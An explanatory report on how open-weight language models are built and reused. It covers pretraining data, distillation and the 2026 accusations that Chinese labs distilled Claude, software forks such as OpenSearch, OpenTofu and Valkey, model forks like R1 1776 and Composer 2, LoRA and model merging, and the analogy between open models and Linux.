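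Other developers have made different trade-offs between size and quality. The first version of Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), had 3 trillion tokens and combined web pages with code, books and scientific papers. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which language models generated 1.9 trillion, mostly by rephrasing existing pages. A developer using these datasets avoids most of the cost of collecting and cleaning web text, but still has to choose a mixture of data, create data for post-training and pay for training.

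New web text is getting harder to collect. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined 14,000 websites that had contributed to common training sets. Many had recently changed robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated visitors may copy. Within about a year, these changes had restricted at least 5 percent of the tokens in C4, a widely used set of web text, and at least 28 percent of those from its most important, actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45 percent of C4. Existing copies remain usable and crawlers can ignore robots.txt, so these figures measure withdrawn consent better than lost data. The restrictions probably hurt small developers and nonprofits most, because large companies can pay publishers for licences.

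Kandpal and colleagues (2025) tested whether public domain and openly licensed text is enough to train a capable language model. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, they gathered 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources and trained two models with 7 billion parameters each. These performed about as well as the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had used similar amounts of compute, though Llama 2 was already two years old. At four characters per token, 8 terabytes is about 2 trillion tokens, while Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight models rose 3.1-fold a year between 2022 and mid-2025.

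### How distillation works

A developer can also get training data from another model. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* distinguishes two meanings of "distillation". In the original one, from 2015, a small "student" model learns to match all the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to the next token. If the teacher gives token x the probability p(x) and the student gives it q(x), training minimises

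−Σ p(x) log q(x)

over all possible tokens. In today's looser sense, the student learns only from the text the teacher wrote, so training minimises −log q(x) for the one token that appears. If the teacher thought one word had a 60 percent chance and another 35 percent, the text contains one of them and says nothing about the other. An API normally doesn't reveal enough to use the original method on someone else's model, so the accusations described below concern the looser one.

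The developer first collects prompts, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The teacher model answers them, preferably with its reasoning, and a program or another model removes wrong or badly written answers. The student model then trains on the rest, learning to predict the teacher's text token by token. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), an account of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an example from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

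DeepSeek did this on a larger scale with its own model. It used R1 to produce most of a set of 800,000 examples and fine-tuned several smaller Qwen models on them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the set at about 4 billion tokens and compares the results:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
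| Qwen copy | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen copy | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen copy | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen copy | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest copy lost little of its teacher's score on MATH but nearly two thirds of it on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test mentioned earlier, it scored only nine points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. An easy benchmark can therefore make a small copy look much closer to its teacher than it is. The 32-billion-parameter copy needs much less memory than R1 but not much less computing, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

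Epoch AI's article says these copies learned from R1's full probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on the written examples. That makes the results more relevant to other developers, who usually see only a model's text. DeepSeek also reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, without distilling R1 first, scored 47 percent on AIME, compared with 72.6 percent for the distilled copy.

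Distillation did not replace pretraining. Alibaba had already pretrained the Qwen2.5 models on as many as 18 trillion tokens, thousands of times more text than DeepSeek added. Distillation does not replace reinforcement learning either, according to Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* in Interconnects. The student model still has to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the computing at that stage.

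Choosing a teacher model also takes research. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that open projects have struggled to use the strongest models, and that a smaller model is often the best teacher. He thinks distillation helps most when a developer moves into an unfamiliar field, such as research-level physics, and needs good examples to start from. He expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance.

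### The accusations against Chinese developers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in breach of its terms and its ban on use in China. Anthropic said the companies had targeted coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. It also acknowledged that distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is a legitimate technique that developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models.

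None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Others responded by pointing to Anthropic's own conduct. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) notes that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had trained on pirated books. The article also mentions that Stanford's Alpaca, an early open model, learned from the output of OpenAI's models. These points are a fair criticism of the word "theft", but they don't address whether the companies broke Anthropic's terms.

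DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges in the February figures, and Lambert judged that their effect on its next model would be negligible. He estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges together contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That much data could noticeably improve a model's post-training. By comparison, the fine-tuning set for Ai2's Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens, and Alpaca's about 10 million.

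Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, gave much larger numbers. Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies but gave no total for one of them, SenseTime.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
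| Z.ai | Not accused | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No total given |

DeepSeek's total had grown 80-fold, so Lambert's February judgement may no longer apply to the company. But the number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a model learned, because some requests were only for Claude to grade or clean up other data. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and supports the export controls that the accusations help to justify, although it is the only company that can see this traffic.

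In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee's sarcastic reply that Fable had come out only two weeks before K3. Lambert agrees that the dates make it unlikely that K3 was distilled from Fable. The dates don't rule out distillation from older Claude models, which are the ones Anthropic said Moonshot had used in its September report.

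Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint warning on September 8 naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. China's foreign ministry rejected what it called "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in state media, quotes the commerce ministry as saying that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere and threatening to retaliate against any sanctions. An American official cited by AsiaOne said that in private talks in July, Chinese officials had been open to acting against real intellectual-property theft but promised nothing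 specific.

Distillation is not itself illegal, but according to Fudan University's article, no clear precedent establishes whether training on a competitor's outputs infringes its intellectual property. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on terms of service that restrict using their models' answers to build competing models. These terms also bind American startups, but startups can use many open-weight models as teachers instead. Sequoia Capital gives the example of Thinking Machines, which used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its model Inkling.

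### What enforcement has changed

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about suspected distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The same month, the White House published a memo promising government help, and a House of Representatives committee approved a bill against the practice. A proposal published in Just Security would add export restrictions and financial sanctions on the companies responsible. Anthropic has introduced identity checks for suspicious accounts and software that detects and blocks distillation. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the original reasoning.

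These defences may have slowed at least one developer. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. One of the unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributed the delay partly to better safeguards. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4 that month, building on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Many Chinese developers have turned to distilling Google's Gemini since Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their controls, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. If only some leading developers block distillation, they may mainly shift it to their competitors.

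Interconnected, a blog on technology and China, argues that a lasting block would set followers back temporarily, and would hurt independent labs more than large companies such as ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data.

### Whether a lab with a tenth of the computing can keep up

American and Chinese sources disagree about how much distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that it is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anson Ho approached the question more generally in Epoch AI's April article. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Ho asked whether a developer could make up for a disadvantage of that size by using its chips more efficiently. The gap that remains is

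10 × (leader's efficiency ÷ follower's efficiency)

A technique that triples both companies' efficiency leaves the gap at ten, while one that triples only the follower's reduces it to about three.

Ho expects the leaders to invent better methods at least as fast as followers do. A shortage of chips encourages followers to find more efficient methods, and DeepSeek has produced several, including a way to reduce the memory a model needs while generating text. But testing ideas takes chips too, and some of the best inventions save more at larger scales. The leaders can also hire more of the best researchers. Junior salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice DeepSeek's, even after adjusting for living costs.

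Copying the leaders' methods is easier. Within seven months of DeepMind announcing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team used limited public information to build one nearly as good. Several developers also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Yet a follower has to work out the details and then do a new training run that takes perhaps three months, while the leader keeps improving its models. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final runs, which suggests that they have to do most of the research despite copying. Leaders can also copy, especially from developers that publish their methods.

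Ho found that only distillation clearly favours the follower, since the leader has already paid to train the teacher model. The size of the benefit is uncertain. Models distilled from R1 needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models to reach the same GPQA score, and over a hundred times less for MATH, but gains on chosen benchmarks may not extend to other work. Olmo 3 provides broader evidence. Ho says it beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, though Ai2 itself claimed only to have narrowed the gap with Qwen3. Because distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's method, Ho treats sixfold as an upper limit on its benefit. Overall, he guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap several times but does not close it.

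Ho's estimate fits later releases fairly well. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute and the same efficiency would be about 17 months behind. The best open-weight models have been about four months behind, and the leaders' runs grow only 1.7-fold in that time. Staying that close with a tenth of the compute would require about six times the leaders' efficiency (10 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 6). Private benchmarks show a lag of eight to ten months, which would require about three times the leaders' efficiency. These figures combine the gains from inventing, copying and distilling. They also depend on the best open developers having a tenth of the leaders' compute, and nobody has published a good estimate of Moonshot's.

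According to Lawfare, DeepSeek's own report on V4, released in April 2026, estimated that the model was three to six months behind the frontier. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to distil American models' cybersecurity skills before releasing GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 then became the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, but it still trailed closed models by six to seven months, longer than the general lag. Kimi K3 did well without any plausible help from Fable, so access to the latest teacher model can't be essential.

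More computing power isn't enough either. Meta has a large stock of chips, but its Muse Spark Open did far worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro on Amazon's private software tasks. However, Meta had kept its newer versions closed.

Distillation could also become less useful if leading developers keep their strongest models to themselves, because followers can distil only from models they can access. But a student model can surpass its teacher. Lambert gave an example from Anthropic, where the smaller Sonnet model was for a time better than any released version of the larger Opus, which he believes was its teacher. His example counts against US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's later claim, made in September, that China can "never get ahead" by distilling.

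### What the Olmo 3 recipe lets others reproduce

Olmo 3, which Ai2 released in November 2025, combines open tools, open data and other models' outputs. Ai2 published the weights of its 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, along with the training code, the data for each stage and intermediate checkpoints. Another team can therefore test a new kind of reinforcement learning by starting from the checkpoint just before that stage and repeating only the last part of training. It can also check whether a group of documents taught the model a skill by removing them and training again.

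Repeating the whole pretraining run is affordable for a well-funded university or a startup. The 32-billion model trained on about 6 trillion tokens, so

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

At the chip speeds and prices used earlier for Llama 3.1, this takes about 800,000 chip-hours and costs $1.2 million to $2.4 million.

The published data may save even more than that. Lambert says the team used millions of chip-hours on a government supercomputer, plus donated cloud credits, to generate synthetic data that anyone can now download. Many of those chips were slower than H100s, so the hours aren't directly comparable with H100-hours.

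However, Olmo's recipe has been proven only at its own scale, and Grok 4 took more than 400 times as much training compute. A team that wanted to use the recipe at that scale would first have to test which of Ai2's choices still worked, and those experiments would need far more chips than Ai2 had.

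## What a fork of code gives and what a fork of a model gives

Most people who build on an open model download the finished weights and change them rather than repeat the training from a recipe like Olmo 3's. They often call the result a fork, a term borrowed from software. Software forks have sometimes freed users from a vendor that changed its terms, so many people expect open-weight models to offer the same protection.

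### What counts as a fork

A fork is an independent line of development that starts from a copy of existing code or weights. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) calls this a hard fork. A "social fork" is a copy a programmer makes on GitHub to prepare changes for the original project.

An inference provider that hosts Kimi unchanged has a copy of it, not a fork. Fine-tuning produces a fork if somebody goes on developing the changed model separately. A distilled model is not a fork of its teacher, because it learned from the teacher's answers and contains none of its weights. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 is a hard case because it started from Alibaba's weights and trained on R1's answers. It is a derivative of Qwen but is only distilled from R1. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, counting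 a model as derived if it takes another model's weights and trains, compresses or merges them, but not if it only uses the same architecture or code.

A code fork begins with the complete source, including the scripts and tests needed to turn it into a working program. Its developers can also merge later changes from the original. Merging software compares the two versions with their last common ancestor and combines edits to different lines, and a person resolves conflicts where both versions changed the same line. The developers can therefore add features and still take a security fix made elsewhere, as long as the licence allows it. The fork does not inherit the original project's name or staff.

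### Three forks that followed a licence change

Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis each moved a popular open-source program to a licence that restricted competitors, and each time other companies forked the last open version. Foster used the record of commits (saved changes) to count who wrote the code before and after, and worked out each person's employer from profiles, email addresses and manual searches. The table includes people with at least ten commits for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, and at least five for the rest.

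| Project | Period | From the leading company | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | Year before the change | 67 (Elastic) | 3 |
| Elasticsearch | Year after | 65 (Elastic) | 2 |
| OpenSearch | First year | 7 (Amazon) | 2 |
| OpenSearch | Year to September 2024 | 40 (Amazon) | 6 |
| Terraform | Year before the change | 21 (HashiCorp) | 2 |
| Terraform | Year after | 24 (HashiCorp) | 2 |
| OpenTofu | First year | 10 (Spacelift) | 21 |
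| Redis | Year before the change | 6 (Redis) | 12 |
| Redis | Six months after | 7 (Redis) | 0 |
| Valkey | First six months | 13 (Amazon) | 16 |

Elasticsearch is a search engine that many companies use to search their websites and internal records. Elastic changed its licence in February 2021, complaining that Amazon profited from the software without contributing enough. Amazon announced a fork called OpenSearch that April and paid for most of the work. Few people at Amazon knew the code, since Elastic's employees had written 96 percent of the lines added in the previous year. According to AWS's *Introducing OpenSearch*, the team also had to remove Elastic's commercial features and branding, and the first release was not ready for production.

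Customers of Amazon's hosted service could upgrade in place, although AWS warned that they could not undo the upgrade. Other users had a problem with client libraries, the code through which an application communicates with the search engine. WP Tavern's *Elastic Hits Back at OpenSearch* reports that Elastic began adding checks that stopped its libraries from working with the fork. Amazon then announced forks of twelve of Elastic's client projects, listed in AWS's *Keeping clients of OpenSearch and Elasticsearch compatible with open source*. Compatibility still declined as the two programs developed, and OpenSearch says that no Elasticsearch client is fully compatible with version 2.0 or later.

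Amazon's regular contributors wrote 80 percent of the lines added in OpenSearch's first year and 63 percent in the year before September 2024, when Amazon handed the project to the Linux Foundation. Total downloads passed 1 billion by August 2025 (Linux Foundation, *OpenSearch Software Foundation Marks 1-Year Anniversary*, 2025) and 2 billion by July 2026 (Linux Foundation, *OpenSearchCon North America 2026 to Showcase Five Years of Innovation*, 2026). These totals are a poor measure of the number of users, because automated systems often download the same software repeatedly. Large users include the physics laboratory CERN, which runs OpenSearch on 1.4 petabytes of data.

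OpenTofu is a fork of Terraform made by companies with a direct commercial interest in it. Terraform lets engineers describe servers and networks in text files, then sets them up automatically. In August 2023, HashiCorp announced a new licence for all future releases, saying it wanted more control over how others commercialised its products (HashiCorp, 2023). Several companies that sold services around Terraform asked HashiCorp to reconsider, then forked the program within weeks. Spacelift, env0 and Harness each pledged to pay for five full-time developers for at least five years, and Scalr pledged three, according to OpenTofu.

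Nobody who contributed regularly to OpenTofu in its first year had contributed to Terraform before. Spacelift's employees wrote 55 percent of the new lines and Harness's wrote less than 2 percent, although the two companies had made equal pledges. Most Terraform users had no legal need to switch. Spacelift's *Terraform License Change (BUSL/BSL)* explains that the restriction applies to companies that offer Terraform to others in competition with the vendor's paid products. Spacelift is one of those competitors, so it had little reason to understate the restriction.

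Switching from Terraform to OpenTofu was fairly easy. A team could load its state file (Terraform's record of its existing servers) into OpenTofu and check that the program proposed no changes. Quali, a software vendor, reports that the investment company Fidelity moved over 50,000 state files with little technical difficulty. Futuriom's *Fidelity Ditches Terraform for OpenTofu* (2025) reports that Fidelity then made OpenTofu its default. Going back may be harder for teams that use the state file encryption OpenTofu added in 2024, because they would have to decrypt their files first. TechTarget noted that Terraform lacked this feature.

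OpenTofu had more than 10 million downloads from GitHub by March 2026, according to *OpenTofu Day* (2026), an announcement from CNCF, the Linux Foundation's cloud-software arm. The fork did not lead HashiCorp to reverse its licence change, and Spacelift says that IBM kept the licence terms after buying the company in February 2025.

Valkey, a fork of Redis, had the most experienced team. Redis keeps data in memory so that applications can retrieve it quickly. In the year before Redis changed its licence in March 2024, regular contributors from other companies made 54 percent of commits. They wrote only 12 percent of the added lines, but a few very large changes inflated the Redis company's total. Eight days after the licence change, some of these contributors launched Valkey at the Linux Foundation with public support from their employers. Amazon, Google, Huawei and Ericsson had staff working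 on it in its first six months.

Valkey began as a copy of Redis 7.2.4, so users of that version or an earlier one could switch with few changes. All the regular outside contributors left Redis. Foster (2026) found in *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* that Valkey had 52 regular contributors from 13 companies in its first year, and that 22 of them had worked on Redis. Foster also found signs in GitHub activity that all three original programs lost users to their forks, especially Terraform and Redis, though GitHub activity is only a rough guide to how much people use a program.

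Elastic and Redis both later returned to open source in part by adding the AGPL as a licence option, Elastic in August 2024 and Redis in May 2025. The AGPL is an open-source licence that requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to publish the changes. Elastic denied that it was admitting a mistake and argued that its original licence change had "worked" because Amazon now had its own product under its own name. A study by the analyst firm RedMonk, which Foster cites, found no evidence that such changes improved vendors' financial results. Both could be true, since a company can settle a naming dispute without earning more.

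The reversals did not reunite the projects. OpenSearch and Valkey have permissive licences, so Elastic and Redis can copy their improvements, but the forks cannot copy AGPL code without accepting that licence's conditions. OpenTofu faces a similar barrier with newer Terraform code. In April 2024 HashiCorp accused OpenTofu of copying code released under the restrictive licence, which OpenTofu denied. All three forks can still merge work from their own contributors, which has been enough to keep them going.

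### R1 1776 and Composer

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence. The model often refused to answer questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, or repeated the Chinese government's position. A month later the American search company Perplexity published a modified version called R1 1776. Experts hired by Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects. The company collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, paired the prompts with factual answers and trained R1 on these pairs. In Perplexity's own tests on more than 1,000 questions, the new model rarely avoided the subject, and its scores in mathematics and reasoning barely changed.

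Perplexity achieved this without DeepSeek's training data and with a much smaller computing budget. But its training may have suppressed the old behaviour without removing it. Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. It answered freely at full precision, but some refusals came back after quantisation, which shrinks a model by storing each weight less precisely.

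R1 1776 also did not benefit when DeepSeek released a better R1 in May 2025. To catch up, Perplexity would have had to repeat its training and testing on the new weights. Instead, it withdrew R1 1776 from its API that August, saying the model had not kept pace with recent improvements. Anyone who has the weights can still run it.

Cursor's Composer 2 shows how far a company can develop someone else's model. Cursor launched it in March 2026 without naming the base model. Within a day or so, a user found an identifier in Cursor's API that referred to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, and one of its founders said leaving this out of the announcement had been a mistake.

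Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the finished model had gone into the Kimi base, though outsiders cannot check this figure. If it is right, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing as Moonshot's. That is far above the one-third threshold at which European guidelines treat a company as the provider of a new model.

Kimi K2.5's licence had the same branding rule as Kimi K3's. Cursor's reported revenue, about $2 billion a year, was well above the rule's threshold of $20 million a month, but its product did not show the model's name. Moonshot said Cursor was using the model through an authorised commercial partnership with the inference provider Fireworks. A separate agreement may have replaced the public terms, so the case does not show whether Moonshot would enforce the branding rule against a company without such an agreement.

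### What a model fork lacks

Perplexity and Cursor both started with a working product, as OpenTofu's developers did. When their fork needs a successor, OpenTofu's developers can rewrite any part of the program and rebuild it on ordinary computers. By contrast, a team with only a model's weights can fine-tune the model but usually cannot rebuild it, because model developers seldom describe their training data well enough, as Mozilla found.

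Maintaining a fork of code also costs much less than keeping a frontier model competitive. The pledges to OpenTofu cover 18 developers for five years. At an assumed $200,000 a year each, that is $18 million, less than half the cost of renting the chips for just the final training run of Llama 3.1 405B. Several medium-sized companies together could afford to maintain Terraform's code indefinitely, but to keep a frontier model competitive they would need to pay for new training runs every year or so.

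A model fork can reduce this cost by moving to another developer's newer base, but then it depends on that developer continuing to release weights. Cursor could apply its methods and training problems to a later Kimi or to Amazon's Ergo, but it would have to repeat much of the training, because its improvements to K2.5 are changes to that model's weights.

Improvements from separate forks are hard to combine for the same reason. A fix for a broken login page may change three lines of code, which a programmer can read and copy into another version. Fine-tuning changes a large number of weights slightly, and any one weight may affect many abilities. If one team fine-tunes a model for medicine and another for law, no one can pick out a separate set of medical weights and add them to the legal version. The teams could pool their training data and fine-tune again if both kept the data and are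 willing to share it.

### How well LoRA and model merging work

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) partly solves this by keeping the changes in a separate file. A model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and learns a small correction made from two thin matrices, B and A:

new matrix = W + BA

A square matrix in Llama 3.1 405B can have 16,384 rows and columns, or about 268 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the correction has 2 × 16,384 × 16 ≈ 524,000 trainable numbers, 512 times fewer. Users can download the base model once and then switch between corrections for different jobs. Hu and colleagues introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021). They cut the number of trainable parameters in GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000 and matched ordinary fine-tuning on several tasks.

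LoRA works less well when a model has a lot to learn. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024) found that LoRA usually fell short of full fine-tuning when training Llama 2 models on programming and mathematics, but preserved more of the models' other abilities. Thinking Machines reported in 2025 that LoRA could match full fine-tuning on small datasets and in reinforcement learning. LoRA is therefore better suited to teaching a model a particular style or narrow skill than to adding a large body of knowledge. A LoRA file also works only with the model it was trained on, or at best a closely related one, so a company that switches to a new base model usually has to train again.

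Model merging tries to combine forks directly. In one simple method, the developer subtracts the base model's weights from each fine-tuned version, adds up the differences and applies them to the base:

merged weights = base + λ × [(fork 1 − base) + (fork 2 − base)]

The number λ controls the strength of the changes, and the developer chooses it by testing. Combining forks this way needs no further training, but they must all come from the same base, because a given position in Kimi's weights, for example, has no counterpart in Qwen's.

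Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this method on image classifiers in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Merging two specialists kept about 99 percent of their accuracy on average, while the best merge of eight kept about 91 percent. Some changes reinforce each other, but others change the same weights in different directions, and these conflicts build up as more forks are added. Software that merges code reports a conflict when two people have edited the same line, but a conflict between weights shows up only as worse answers, possibly on a task that nobody tested.

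Merging works best inside one organisation, where a team can plan for it. Meta, for example, averaged versions of Llama 3 from different post-training experiments. Merging has remained a minor technique on Hugging Face. Longpre and colleagues found that merged models' share of downloads fell from 3.8 percent in 2023 to 1.3 percent in 2025, while the share of models made with LoRA and similar methods rose from 6.1 to 8.8 percent.

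### How many models descend from others

Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted each user at most once a day for each model and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Trained annotators then examined 2,875 of the most popular models, which accounted for about half of all downloads, and recorded how each was made.

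At least 41 percent of downloads in this smaller group went to models derived from others. Fine-tuning on examples accounted for 21 percent, further pretraining for 16 percent and quantisation for 4 percent. Three groups that mainly convert models into more convenient formats received over 22 percent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Their conversions let large models run on ordinary machines but do not generally change what the models can do. A count of derivatives therefore greatly overstates the number of independent lines of development.

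Derivatives trace back to more than a handful of companies. When Longpre and colleagues credited downloads of derived models to the makers of the base models, developers outside the top 20 still had more than half of recent downloads, up from about 20 percent a few years earlier. Concentration began to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen grew. These figures cover every kind of model, including image generators and small text classifiers, and half of the models downloaded in 2025 had fewer than about 400 million parameters. The base models for large language models probably come from far fewer developers, because large language models cost much more to pretrain.

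In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) counted models instead of downloads. They collected the public descriptions of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and used the "base model" labels to draw family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over several generations. Of the 18 made directly from IBM's model, 13 were quantised versions and five were fine-tuned. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had descendants.

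They also compared the wording of related models' descriptions to measure how similar the models were. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more alike than a parent and its child. That could mean developers tend to modify models in similar ways, but the comparison did not examine weights or test behaviour, so it may partly reflect similar habits in filling out the descriptions. Descriptions became shorter and more standardised over successive generations, which makes a model's history harder to trace.

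Licences changed too, usually from restrictive to permissive. For instance, models labelled with the Llama 3 licence tended to have descendants labelled Apache 2.0. A new label does not cancel Meta's conditions, so a company that relies on the label could break Meta's licence without having seen it. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for open source outweighs the pressure to comply.

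Neither study can include a model that its maker keeps private. Composer 2 was one of the best-known derivatives of an open model, but Cursor sold access to it without publishing the weights, so it would not have appeared in the family trees or the download counts.

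## How far the comparison with Linux and GitHub holds

Model forks resemble software forks less than one might expect from the name, but the best-known case for open models rests on a broader comparison with Linux. Linux is a free kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and shares it among programs. Mark Zuckerberg made the comparison in *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, a letter Meta published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and Lawfare points out that Meta's case for openness relies heavily on it. Zuckerberg wrote that the big technology companies had each invested in their own closed version of Unix, an older operating system. Linux attracted users because it was cheaper and they could change it, and in time it became more advanced and more secure than any closed Unix. He expected AI to develop the same way and predicted that Llama models would be the most advanced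 in the industry from 2025.

A more cautious version appeared in July 2026, after the White House had floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by August 3, including Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic. It credits open-source software with giving American engineers a shared foundation and says open weights could do the same. But it recommends keeping frontier models for the hardest problems and using cheaper ones for everything else, so its argument doesn't depend on open models becoming the best. Zuckerberg returned to the subject in an essay that August, arguing, according to Fortune (2026), that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models were needed to compete with DeepSeek and Moonshot.

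The 2024 argument relies on four assumptions that held for Linux: many contributors can improve one shared product, newcomers can join cheaply, companies will fund the product because they earn their money elsewhere, and users gain as it catches up with closed rivals.

### How a change gets into Linux

A programmer who wants to change Linux writes a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add. Under the process described in the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*, the programmer emails the patch to a public mailing list, where other developers criticise it and ask for revisions. If the maintainer responsible for that part of the kernel accepts the patch, they add it to their own copy of the code. A test version called linux-next combines the maintainers' copies so that developers can see early whether changes conflict.

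Every two or three months Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, spends about two weeks merging the maintainers' collections of patches into the main version. For the next six to ten weeks he accepts little except fixes, and developers often undo a patch that breaks something that used to work. Only Torvalds can merge changes into the main version, but he mostly trusts the maintainers. For one 2011 release, he personally chose 112 of more than 9,500 patches.

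Linux 7.0, released in April 2026, contained 14,251 changes by 2,362 developers, 489 of them first-time contributors (Corbet 2026, *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*). They worked for at least 225 employers. Intel's staff made 10.8 percent of the changes, Google's 7.5 percent and AMD's 6.6 percent. Developers known to have no employer behind their work made 4.2 percent. Another 11.7 percent came from people whose employer Corbet could not identify, so unpaid volunteers made at most about 16 percent. Linux today is mainly a joint project of companies, and none of them does more than a small part of the work. Applying the concentration index used earlier for sales to employers' shares of these changes gives a score below 600, compared with more than 4,000 for enterprise spending on models.

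Many contributors to the Linux kernel leave quickly, but their patches stay in the kernel. In *Development statistics for 6.19* (2026), Corbet followed 5,424 people who first contributed between early 2019 and mid-2022. About 36 percent contributed to only one release, and 32 percent contributed to at least four.

AI is making patches easier to write. Only 31 changes in Linux 7.0 had a tag saying that an AI tool had helped, although Corbet suspects many contributors leave the tag out. By Linux 7.2, in August, about 5 percent of changes had the tag (OMG! Ubuntu, 2026). Linux 7.4 had the busiest merge period on record, with 19,671 commits (Slashdot, *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History*, 2026). Torvalds thought AI might not be the only reason. Developers also expect 7.4 to receive long-term support, which gives them a reason to get their work into that release (Rudra,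 *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge*, 2026). The kernel's rules still require a person to certify each contribution (TNW, *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*), so human attention may limit how fast the project can grow.

### Attempts to pool the training of a model

Armilla AI's *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* says, "Nobody submits a patch to a weight file." Changes to weights are hard to combine, so people who want to build a model together have to pool something else, such as data, experiments or chips.

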